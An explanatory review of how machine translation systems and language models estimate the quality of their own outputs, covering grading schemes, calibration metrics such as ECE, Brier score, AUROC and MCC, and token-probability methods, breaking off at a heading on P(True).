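# Can language models estimate and communicate the quality of their own output before users rely on it?

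## What a quality estimate is and what users need from it

A quality estimate is a score or label for how good a particular output is, made without a correct answer to compare the output with. It may be a number beside a translation, a highlighted phrase, or a sentence such as "I am about 80% sure". Machine translation researchers have worked on such estimates for more than twenty years. More recently, researchers have studied the closely related question of whether the confidence of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, matches how often their answers are right.

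Suppose an English speaker wants to share official COVID-19 guidance with a Spanish-speaking neighbour but cannot read the machine translation. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, gave this decision to 72 English speakers with little or no Spanish. Each judged 20 translations, of which bilingual annotators had labelled ten safe to share and ten in need of review first. Without help, participants judged 73% of the safe translations safe to share, but also 49% of those that needed review. They could therefore distinguish the two groups to some extent, perhaps by recognising numbers and lookalike words.

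Suppose someone asks a chatbot what year the bridge in her grandmother's village opened. The chatbot answers in a fluent sentence, and she has no archive to check it against. Knowing that the chatbot is right 90% of the time doesn't help her much with this answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) make this point in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* with two models that are both right 90% of the time. If one model's errors come with low confidence and the other's look exactly like its correct answers, the first is far more useful, even though their accuracy scores are the same.

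### Token probabilities and post-training

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. The software picks a token, appends it and repeats. Neural translation systems work the same way, as Stahlberg (2019), in *Neural Machine Translation*, sets out, with the source sentence in place of the prompt. Multiplying the steps gives the probability of the whole output:

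$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x) \cdot P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

Here $x$ is the question or source text, and $y$ is an output of $T$ tokens, $y_1$ to $y_T$. Each factor is the probability of one token given $x$ and the tokens before it. The product shrinks as the text gets longer. Ten tokens with probability 0.9 each give a product of 0.35, and twenty give 0.12, although the model's confidence was the same at every step. Researchers therefore often take the $T$-th root, which gives 0.9 in both cases.

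This number measures how likely the model was to write those words, and its formula has no term for whether they are true. Whether the probability still tracks truth is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on training.

Training has two main stages. A model first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on example conversations and rewarding the answers they prefer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after post-training on multiple-choice questions from 57 disciplines. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points on average. The calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and actual success rate, rose by 13.1 points,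 and by 15.8 when the questions came in the chat format that ordinary users see. The increase varied a lot between models. Without the chat format, the gap went from about 6 points to 8 in the largest Llama model tested, and from about 6 to 38 in a small Gemma model.

The effect of post-training on confidence depends on the training method. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports an average calibration error of 0.034 after training on selected examples, against 0.135 after reinforcement learning, which trains models through rewards. Further training on examples also restored calibration that reinforcement learning had degraded. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) reports that position in the text matters too. In models trained by reinforcement learning, confidence starts out almost the same for correct and incorrect reasoning, then separates quickly once the model has committed to a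 line of argument. Anyone building an estimate from token probabilities should test it on the exact model version that users will get, because figures for the base model may not carry over.

### Quality, correctness and choice of wording

People use "confidence" loosely for at least three quantities, and mixing them up causes real trouble.

Quality is a matter of degree. A translation that carries the full meaning but reads stiffly might get 80 out of 100 from a grader. Correctness is different, because a claim about the year a bridge opened is either right or wrong. An average score hides this difference. A predicted score of 80 fits a translation that every grader would put near 80, but it fits equally well a translation with a four in five chance of being perfect and a one in five chance of giving the neighbour the opposite of the guidance. The English speaker can send the stiff translation,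 but she would want to know about the risk of a reversed meaning in the other.

The remaining quantity is the model's uncertainty between acceptable wordings. "Wash your hands often" can become "Lávese las manos con frecuencia" or "Lávese las manos a menudo", and both are fine. If a model gives each a probability of 0.45, whichever one it writes looks uncertain, even though the model has put 0.9 on the same message. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider this the field's main unsolved problem, because when many answers are valid, there is no single target text whose probability can be measured. Grouping answers by meaning and adding their probabilities, as with the two 0.45s here, is a start. Statisticians call unavoidable uncertainty, such as this choice of wording, aleatoric, and uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge epistemic. A user needs a warning if the model has never learned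 the Spanish for "quarantine", but not if it is choosing between two good ways to say "often".

An estimate of any of these quantities can come from three places:

- Internal signals are measurements of the model's token probabilities or of its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it writes.
- Verbalized confidence is the number or phrase that the model writes when someone asks how sure it is.
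- A separate estimator is another model that reads the output and judges it.

Translation researchers call an estimator reference-free if it uses only the source text and the machine translation, with no human translation for comparison. Only this kind can help the English speaker, who has no human translation. For the question about the bridge, verbalized confidence has the practical advantage of appearing in the text, while most users never see token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model's token probabilities may be well calibrated when its verbalized confidence is not, or the reverse.

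### How people grade translations

Researchers train translation quality estimators on human grades, or at least test them against those grades, so what a score means depends on how people graded. Two grading schemes matter most at WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, which runs open competitions in translation and translation evaluation.

*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) introduced the ESA scheme. A grader works through a document in segments, each between a sentence and a paragraph long. She marks each faulty stretch as a minor error (bad grammar, say) or a major one (changed meaning), then gives the whole segment a score from 0 to 100. The marking comes first so that she can see the errors when she picks the score. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) lists the anchors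 that graders received that year: 0 for broken, 33 for flawed, 66 for good and 100 for perfect.

In the other scheme, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), trained experts mark and classify each error but don't give an overall score. The score is calculated from the error penalties, usually 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one.

Lavie and colleagues illustrate their competition with the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian"), which a system has translated as "I don't speak Spanish!" In their example, this translation scores 25 out of 100, between broken and flawed. If an MQM grader marked "Spanish" as a major error and "I" and the exclamation mark as minor ones, the total would be −5 − 1 − 1 = −7.

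No fixed rule converts one number into the other. A score of −7 is very bad for a four-word sentence but might be respectable for a long paragraph. Kocmi and colleagues point out that a segment with two major errors scores −10, while the same segment written out twice scores −20, though the quality hasn't changed. Counting errors can also penalize one mistake twice. In one of their examples, "I've entered the burrata dimension" was translated into German with a verb for entering data. Correcting this changes two words, so the grader marked two spans for one mistake, but still gave the sentence 70.

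Human grades are noisy too. When two teams graded the same systems under ESA, one marked 0.45 errors per segment and the other 1.00. For 2026, WMT moved to contrastive ESA, a newer version in which graders see several translations of the same document side by side and score in steps of 5 against fuller descriptions. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on English-to-Japanese translations. Two professionals scoring the same translation still differed by 13 to 20 points on average, depending on the set-up.

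*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that professional translators following a more careful procedure caught 90% of the errors that WMT's ESA graders had marked, while the WMT graders had marked only 21% of the errors found with the careful procedure. Some of the difference may be subtle points that no reader would mind, but a segment with no marked errors can still contain some.

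*In the Blind* (2026) counts 102,060 graded items and 561,481 error spans across 48 systems in the WMT26 release. With that much data, individual graders' quirks largely average out when the aim is to rank systems. But a quality estimate is about a single segment, where those quirks don't average out. By the same count, only 19% of the segment-and-system pairs had more than one grading.

### Where the research came from

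The earliest systematic work dates from the era of statistical machine translation, when systems relied on counts of words and phrases in existing translations. In *Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation*, Blatz, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2004) tested several methods for judging whether whole sentences and individual words in Chinese-to-English translations were correct. It was not obvious what "correct" meant for a translation, so they proposed several definitions.

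WMT has run a competition in quality estimation since 2012. *Findings of the WMT 2021 Shared Task on Quality Estimation* (Specia, Blain and colleagues, 2021) describes the tenth edition, by which time the field had settled on several targets. Systems predicted perceived quality on a 0 to 100 scale, the proportion of words an editor would have to change, and whether a sentence contained a critical error, meaning one that could mislead a reader with consequences such as harm to health, safety or legal standing. A sentence can easily do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A dropped "not", for example, takes one word to repair but may be the worst error in the document. In 2025 WMT merged this competition with its older competition for metrics, where systems could also compare a translation with one written by a human.

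Research on whether language models can estimate their own accuracy took shape around 2022. As Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recount, Kadavath and colleagues asked a model whether a proposed answer was correct and used the probability of the token "true" as its confidence. Lin and colleagues trained a model to state its confidence in writing, and the stated confidence tracked accuracy well. Many papers followed, but model developers mostly don't report such results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them, although OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 had included some.

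### Four conditions for showing an estimate

Four conditions seem to determine whether an estimate is worth showing to the English speaker or to the person asking about the bridge.

1. The estimate refers to a defined event. "Quality: 80" leaves the reader guessing, while "the year is correct" does not. For translation, the organisers of WMT26 (2026) introduced a task with an explicit definition: a segment is error-free if it scores at least 85 and graders have marked no error in it, and systems must predict this without a reference. The organisers warn against applying the cut-off to scores from other grading schemes. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, had to deal with this as entrants, because there was little contrastive ESA data to tune on. They looked for a system whose results would hold up if the best cut-off moved somewhat. A clear event can still be the wrong one for the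 user. Of the ten translations that were safe to share in the study by Ki and colleagues, five contained a minor error, so a strict error-free test could hold back text that the neighbour might as well have had.

2. It is calibrated. Of the outputs labelled 80%, about 80% should turn out to meet the definition. A score doesn't acquire this property by running from 0 to 100. On the contrastive ESA scale, 80 means a good translation that needs light proofreading, which is not an 80% chance of anything.

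3. It discriminates, so that outputs that meet the definition tend to get higher estimates than outputs that don't. Calibration alone is too cheap. In the 2021 training data for English to Japanese, 91% of the translations had no critical error. Stamp "91% safe" on every one of them and the label is perfectly calibrated on that data, and nobody learns which translations to hold back.

4. People decide better with it than without it. The comparison is with the user on her own, who already gets 73% of the safe translations right and 51% of the unsafe ones, so most of the room for improvement is in catching bad translations. Ki and colleagues tried showing participants coloured highlights from an automatic estimator and found no significant gain in accuracy. Some participants complained that the highlights sat on Spanish words they couldn't read. An estimate can also do damage through over-reliance,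 which means accepting an output, or following advice about it, when it is wrong: a mistaken "no errors detected" can talk someone out of a doubt that was justified. A set of graded outputs is enough to check calibration and discrimination, but this condition takes an experiment with users.

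## How to measure whether a quality estimate is any good

Testing an estimator requires knowing the confidence it assigned to each output and whether that output was correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that most benchmarks already supply both. The usual measures combine this information into one number in different ways, and they can rank the same two estimators differently.

An overconfident quality estimate can be more useful than a calibrated one for deciding which answers to rely on. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 75 right and 25 wrong. Estimator A gives every answer a confidence of 75%, which matches the actual success rate. Estimator B gives 99% to 60 answers, of which 57 are right, and 80% to the other 40, of which 18 are right. B is overconfident in both groups, since the actual success rates are 95% and 45%. But a user who relies only on the answers B rates at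 99% will get 3 wrong answers out of 60, and A gives her no way to find such a group.

### Expected calibration error

The measure that researchers report most often is expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

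$N$ is the number of answers and $M$ the number of bins. Bin $m$ holds $n_m$ answers, with success rate $\text{acc}_m$ and average confidence $\text{conf}_m$. All of A's answers fall in one bin, where the success rate and average confidence are both 75%, so its ECE is 0, a perfect score. B's ECE is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.164, or about 16 percentage points.

The ECE depends on the choice of bins, sometimes heavily. Suppose B's two groups had received confidence estimates of 77% and 72% instead of 99% and 80%. With ten bins of equal width, all 100 answers fall in the bin from 0.7 to 0.8. Average confidence and the success rate are both 75%, so the ECE is 0. With twenty bins, the two groups fall into different bins and the ECE rises to 0.216, though neither the answers nor the estimates have changed.

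ECE usually changes less than that on real data. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) recalculated one model's ECE under five binning rules and got values from 0.133 to 0.156, and the order of the three versions it compared never changed. Confidence that a model writes out as a number is harder to bin, because models reuse the same few values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, and each model's three most common values covered between 78% and 92% of its responses. Llama 4 Maverick gave exactly 90 in more than a third of its responses. Whether a 90 goes in the bin above or the bin below can therefore matter, and papers differ on this. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) put it in the upper bin in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*,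 while *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) uses the lower one.

ECE also doesn't show whether an estimator is overconfident or underconfident. Leaving out the bins and the absolute value gives a signed gap, average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for an overconfident estimator (+0.164 for B) and negative for an underconfident one. In the signed gap, however, overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others.

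### The Brier score

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A scores 0.75 × 0.25² + 0.25 × 0.75² = 0.1875, and B scores about 0.177, so B now ranks slightly ahead despite its overconfidence.

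Statisticians call the Brier score a proper scoring rule, meaning that an estimator gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually holds. The proof takes one line. If an answer has a chance $q$ of being right and the estimator reports $p$, the expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $p$, so the best report is $p = q$. The squaring is essential because if the penalty were the plain distance between $p$ and $y$, the best strategy would be to round every estimate to 0% or 100%. For an answer with a 45% chance of being right, honestly reporting 45% would give an average penalty of 0.495, while reporting 0% would give only 0.45.

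The same equation explains why B scores better than A. Averaged over all answers, the $(p-q)^2$ part measures miscalibration, and the $q(1-q)$ part is small when the estimator has sorted answers into groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. The two parts are about 0.050 and 0.1275 for B, and 0 and 0.1875 for A. Replacing B's estimates with the true success rates, 95% and 45%, is called recalibration. It removes the miscalibration part and lowers B's score to 0.1275. Recalibration cannot improve A's score, because A has no miscalibration to remove and does not separate answers into groups.

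A Brier score means little without a baseline. An estimator that always reports the model's overall accuracy $a$ scores $a(1-a)$, which is 0.1875 for a model that is right 75% of the time but only 0.0475 for one that is right 95% of the time. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private four-option questions. Its baseline was random guessing with a stated confidence of 25%, which also scores 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. This baseline is too easy for a strong model to beat. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right, so always stating 82.7% confidence would have scored 0.143. The model's actual stated confidence scored 0.103, so it did carry information about individual answers.

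### AUROC

AUROC isolates discrimination. The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", but the number has a simpler reading: pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence. Ties count half, as in the formula that *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(C^{+} > C^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(C^{+} = C^{-})$$

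$C^{+}$ and $C^{-}$ are the confidences of the right and the wrong answer. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The 100 answers form 75 × 25 = 1,875 such pairs. Under B, the right answer has the higher confidence in 57 × 22 = 1,254 of them, and 567 are ties, so the AUROC is (1,254 + 283.5) / 1,875 = 0.82. Under A, every pair is a tie, which gives 0.5. Some papers omit the tie term from the formula, which, taken literally, would give B only 0.67 and A 0. The software's handling of ties is therefore worth checking when models repeat the same few confidence values.

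| | A | B | B with 95% and 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.164 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.1875 | 0.177 | 0.1275 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so it can't reveal miscalibration, and recalibration that preserves the order leaves it unchanged. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), one model had an AUROC of 0.811 and an ECE of 0.331. Its probabilities would have been useful for deciding which answers to check first, but would have badly misled a reader who took them as the actual chance that each answer was correct.

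### Errors against coverage

Most products that use an estimate will set a threshold, release the outputs above it and hold back the rest. Coverage is the share of outputs released, and selective error is the share of released outputs that are wrong. With A, any threshold releases either all the answers or none. With B, a threshold of 90% releases 60 answers, for a coverage of 60% and a selective error of 5%, but it also holds back 18 of the 75 right answers, or 24%.

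The same probability threshold can give very different error rates for different models. Freyer and colleagues tested 13 decision models, which choose from a fixed list of options and return a probability for each, on 1,273 medical questions. Among answers with a probability of at least 0.90, JEV was wrong 1.7% of the time and Solar Decide Flash 12.8%.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, used a simulation to show that even with nearly perfect calibration, reducing errors can mean discarding many correct answers. They generated 25,000 artificial answers, 25% of them wrong, with confidence scores that overlapped between right and wrong answers in a way that imitated published results. They then recalibrated the scores so that only discrimination could limit the outcome. With an AUROC of 0.71, cutting errors from 25% to 5% meant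 discarding 52% of the correct answers. The loss was still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or more.

The 5% error rate in this simulation is a share of all questions, including those left unanswered, so it understates the error rate among the answers a user sees. After the cut at 0.71, the user sees correct answers to 36% of the questions and wrong answers to 5%, so about 12% of the answers shown are wrong. A calculation from the simulation's published distributions shows that limiting wrong answers to 5% of those shown would require discarding about 97% of the correct answers.

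B reaches that stricter target while losing only 24% of correct answers, because its errors are rare in the top group. The simulated estimator with the higher AUROC of 0.85 loses more correct answers than B and still leaves errors on 5% of all questions, compared with 3% for B. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including ones that nobody would use. Yona and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the whole curve of errors against correct answers kept, which anyone choosing a threshold needs anyway.

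### How high AUROC gets in practice

Yona and colleagues found that AUROC for realistic factual questions mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85 in the literature they reviewed. One method averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, and GPT-4o-mini scored only 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies. They wrote that 0.95 was far above anything reported for tasks that depend on knowledge.

Other results from 2026 exceed that range. *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing* (2026) reports 0.85 to 0.94 for its detector on four question sets. The decision models that Freyer and colleagues tested scored 0.77 to 0.90. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked models to state their confidence along with each answer to trivia questions, which gave 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet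 5. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) reached 0.974 on biomedical questions by reading a few internal units of a small model.

AUROC can therefore exceed 0.85, but the highest figures are fragile. Meyer and colleagues had 99 questions per model, and DeepSeek got nine wrong. With so few errors, moving one wrong answer from the bottom of the ranking to the top would lower the AUROC by 0.11. The method that reached 0.974 on biomedical questions fell to 0.628 with the same model on general questions from the NQ-Open dataset.

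Many recent results are much lower. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities and 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence on two sets of hard questions. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports that Apple's on-device model stated an average confidence of 98.8% on factual questions, with an AUROC of 0.471, slightly worse than chance. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 error detectors on 17 datasets using a common procedure. Performance depended on both the task and the model, and access to a model's internals improved the best results but did not make them reliable. A good AUROC on trivia is therefore weak evidence that an estimate will work on obscure questions, such as what year a village bridge opened.

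### Yes-or-no labels and the Matthews correlation coefficient

Many users will see only a label, such as "looks fine" or "check this". If B's 99% answers are labelled "fine" and its 80% answers "check", the "fine" group has 57 right answers and 3 wrong ones, and the "check" group has 18 right and 22 wrong. The label fits 79 of the 100 answers. A can only mark everything "fine", but its label still fits 75. When most outputs are good, the share of fitting labels is therefore only slightly higher for a useful estimator than for one that can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

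The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) corrects for this. It runs from −1 to 1, and labels that have no relation to the truth score 0:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

$TP$ is the number of right answers marked "fine" (57), $FP$ is the number of wrong answers marked "fine" (3), $TN$ is the number of wrong answers marked "check" (22), and $FN$ is the number of right answers marked "check" (18). B scores 1,200 / 2,121 = 0.57. For A the formula gives zero divided by zero, which researchers count as 0 by convention. WMT used this coefficient in 2021 to score how well systems detected critical translation errors.

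MCC still depends on the base rate, the share of outputs that are right, so scores from test sets with different base rates are not comparable. Suppose B went on marking 76% of right answers and 12% of wrong answers as fine, but the chatbot improved until 95% of its answers were right. B's MCC would drop from 0.57 to 0.31, even though B would be just as good at telling right answers from wrong ones.

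Researchers who test how well models mark error spans more often use precision, the share of flagged items that really are errors, and recall, the share of real errors that get flagged. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. If B's "check" label counts as a flag, precision is 22 / 40 = 55%, recall is 22 / 25 = 88% and F1 is 0.68.

Error-free outputs can also distort F1 when it is averaged over translations, because a system that flags nothing gets a perfect score on each of them. In *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026) found that between 19% and 77% of the translations in WMT's expert-graded test sets had no marked error. Under three of the four span-matching rules they compared, one system moved from last of 13 to first when F1 was averaged over translations instead of computed from pooled errors. They recommend pooling the errors.

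### Ranking translations and judging one

Translation researchers have traditionally used quality estimators to pick the best of several translations and to decide which translation system is better, so they mostly measure how well the estimators work for those two tasks.

For individual segments, Lavie and colleagues used pairwise accuracy at WMT25. About 20 systems had translated each source text. For every pair of translations of the same source, the human scores put one ahead or show a tie, and the estimator earns a point if it agrees:

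$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} + \text{pairs tied in both}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Human graders often give two outputs the same score, but an estimator that produces scores like 81.32 and 81.35 almost never does. Tie calibration treats score differences below some margin as ties, and chooses the margin that gives the estimator its highest accuracy. It does not test calibration in the usual sense, which is whether outputs given 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time.

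The organisers used soft pairwise accuracy to measure how well an estimator compares whole systems. For each pair, they tested whether one system beats the other, once with the human scores and once with the estimator's scores, and gave more credit the closer the two p-values were. An estimator loses credit if its scores show a statistically clear difference where the human scores are inconclusive.

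Neither measure shows whether a given translation is safe to send to the neighbour. Suppose graders give three translations of one leaflet 40, 30 and 20 points, and an estimator gives them 95, 93 and 90. The graders give three translations of another leaflet 98, 96 and 92, and the estimator gives them 60, 55 and 50. The estimator orders every pair from the same leaflet correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is perfect. But releasing every translation it scores above 85 would send out the three bad ones and hold back the three good ones.

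Agreement about systems has a different weakness, which is that it can hide large errors in individual segments. An estimator's random errors average out over many segments, just as graders' quirks do. If its scores are off by 30 points in a typical segment, the average over 1,000 segments is off by only about one point. The estimator is then accurate enough to decide which of two systems is better, but far too inaccurate to decide whether to forward this leaflet.

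WMT25 included an estimator that was deliberately given only the source text. It had to give every translation of a source the same score, so it could earn points only where the graders had also recorded a tie, and it finished near the bottom at the segment level. That is fair in a ranking contest, but someone with a single translation would want to know if its source is hard to translate, and pairwise accuracy gives no credit for predicting that.

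Chatbot research usually has the opposite problem, because it pools answers to many questions. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the first question are right and all ten get a score of 1, while only one answer to the second is right and all ten get a score of 0. The AUROC over all 20 answers is 0.9, but within each question it is 0.5. The score separates the easy question from the hard one but doesn't help a user choose between answers to the same question. The paper also tested five models with four measures of token-level certainty, and every combination separated easy questions from hard ones better than it separated right from wrong answers to the same question.

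Both kinds of information help with a decision about one output. The right test for that decision pools outputs from many sources, defines success in advance and checks the estimates against that definition.

### Reading a claim that a model "is calibrated"

Five questions uncover most of what such a claim can leave out.

1. What event does the confidence refer to, and who decided whether it happened? Meyer and colleagues rechecked every answer that their trivia benchmark had marked wrong, and DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 86% to 91%. One reference answer credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, when the model's answer of eight was correct. A mistake like this in the answer key looks exactly like overconfidence. They did not recheck the answers marked right, so any mistakes in the model's favour stayed in.

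2. Which data did the test use? The WMT25 organisers chose source texts that were hard to translate, then had people grade only the half of them on which the systems differed most. This is a sensible way to compare systems, but an estimator calibrated on such data may be far too pessimistic about routine text.

3. What was the base rate, and how many errors were there? High accuracy makes a low ECE easy, because uniformly high confidence will achieve it. It also leaves little to test discrimination with. The rheumatology study gives no AUROC unless a model made at least five errors, and on its exam questions GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna made too few.

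4. Does it hold within subgroups? A's 75% is perfectly calibrated over all 100 answers, but it is 20 points too low for the 60 answers in B's upper group and 30 points too high for the other 40. Discrimination varies too. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 has an AUROC of 0.81 over all subjects, 0.87 in the social sciences and 0.70 in the humanities. Language matters as well: *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found two models much worse calibrated in other languages than in English, whichever of five bin counts it used.

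5. Better than what? The minimum comparison is a constant equal to the model's own accuracy on the same data. The lowest Brier score among the medical decision models, 0.071, belonged to one that got 89% of the questions right. Reporting 89% every time would have scored 0.097.

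## Reading confidence from the model's probabilities, repeated answers and internal states

A developer who can run the model has four main ways to estimate whether an answer is right without asking the model to state its confidence. She can look at the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. She can show the model its answer, ask whether it is correct and read the probability the model assigns to the word "true", a method known as P(True). She can ask the model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Or she can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether an answer is right.

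| Method | Extra cost per answer | Access needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability or entropy | Almost none | Token probabilities | Low scores for good answers that have many possible wordings |
| P(True) | One short query | Token probabilities | Overconfidence after post-training |
| Agreement among repeated answers | Usually 5 to 50 more answers, plus comparing them | Text only | The same mistake in every answer |
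| Probe | Almost none, after training on labelled answers | Activations | New kinds of question |

### Token probabilities in machine translation

By 2020 the best estimators of translation quality were neural networks trained on thousands of human scores. *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation* (Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the translation system's own numbers could replace these estimators. Professional translators scored translations of Wikipedia sentences from 0 to 100 in six language pairs, and the researchers measured how well each automatic score correlated with the human scores. A correlation of 1 means the two scores rise and fall in perfect proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

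The simplest score was the average log-probability of the tokens. Its correlation with the human scores ranged from 0.21 for English-to-German translation to 0.65 for Romanian-to-English. Nearly all the English-to-German translations were good, so there was little variation to predict. The stronger of two trained estimators did better on all six language pairs.

Averaging is one reason token probabilities can be a poor guide to quality. Two translations from Estonian had average log-probabilities of −0.50 and −0.48, or roughly 0.61 and 0.62 per token, but translators gave one 62 points and the other 1. In the bad translation, common function words had very high probabilities and content words had low ones, and averaging hid the difference.

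Token entropy uses the whole distribution at each step, including the tokens that the system didn't pick:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\ln p_t(v)$$

Here $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at step $t$. The entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. The average entropy over the sentence did better than log-probability for Sinhala and Nepali, the two languages with the least training data, and worse for the other four language pairs.

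The scores that rivalled the stronger trained estimator on four of the six language pairs came from dropout, which here means running the network 30 times with a random part switched off each time. The researchers either averaged the probability of the same translation over the 30 runs or let the system translate afresh each time and measured how similar the results were. One Estonian sentence says that people fish for Nile perch in Lake Tanganyika. The system translated it as "There is a silver thread and candle from Tanzeri", and its translations with dropout included a silver bullet, a carpenter and a coffin. For a good translation, the variants were paraphrases of each other.

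Dropout also made the score better at separating familiar from unfamiliar text. The average log-probability was almost the same for sentences from the system's training domain (−0.440) and sentences far from it (−0.445), but with dropout it fell from −0.592 to −0.685. In 2020, a translation system's internals could therefore be used to estimate quality about as well as a trained estimator, but mostly only by running the system 30 times.

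In *Learning Confidence for Transformer-based Neural Machine Translation*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2022) marked every word in 200 Chinese-to-English translations as acceptable or definitely wrong. The translation system had given high probabilities to 35.8% of the wrong words and low probabilities to 24.9% of the acceptable ones.

### When several wordings are right

Much of the underconfidence arises because the model splits probability between good wordings, such as "con frecuencia" and "a menudo" in the handwashing example. After "Lávese las manos", the tokens "con" and "a" might each have a probability of 0.45, and a long sentence contains many such choices.

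Dinh and Niehues (2025), in *Are Generative Models Underconfident?*, correct for this by counting the probabilities of likely alternatives toward a token's score. At each step, their method sorts the vocabulary by probability and finds the sharp drops. For text translation, a drop is sharp if it is larger than both 0.1 and 30% of the probability just before it. The last sharp drop separates the "dominant" tokens from the rest. A dominant token's score is the sum of all the dominant probabilities, and any other token's score is its own probability. In the Spanish example, if the third most likely token has a probability of 0.03, the only sharp drop is from 0.45 to 0.03, so "con" and "a" are both dominant and either one scores 0.90. The sentence's score is the average of its token scores.

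Over 14 combinations of task, model and test set, this method raised the average correlation with quality from 0.09 to 0.29. Token entropy reached 0.22. The 0.09 baseline is weak because it is the product of the probabilities with no correction for length, so some of the gain may come from averaging.

The correction assumes that all likely alternatives are acceptable, but they aren't always. A small speech translation model turned a Chinese sentence about trains and cars into "There we have it." After "There we", the tokens "are", "have" and "go" were all likely, so the method raised the score of a translation unrelated to the source. Similarly, if a chatbot assigns a probability of 0.45 each to 1931 and 1928 as the year the bridge opened, adding them gives 90% confidence in an answer even though both years are equally likely. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification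 in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that groups tokens by meaning instead, still in a single pass. It outscored plain probability with all six models on one set of factual questions.

A model can also score a translation that another system wrote. The software feeds it the finished text token by token and records the probability the model would have given each one. Dinh and Niehues tried this with two models on the output of the best and worst systems from WMT's 2022 competition. Plain probability correlated with the human scores at only 0.05 to 0.07, while their own method reached 0.16 to 0.34. A trained estimator reached 0.20 on the best system's output and 0.45 on the worst system's.

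The paper doesn't explain why plain probability fails so badly in this test. Length probably plays a part, again because the baseline is a plain product of token probabilities, which shrinks as a translation gets longer. But length probably isn't the whole explanation, since the same baseline reached 0.17 and 0.20 when the two models scored their own translations of that test set (the comparison is loose, because an automatic metric replaced the human graders). Wording is the other likely cause. If the scoring model gives "con frecuencia" a very high probability, it gives "a menudo" a low one, however accurate the translation is, and another system's translation will contain many such low-probability wordings.

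### P(True)

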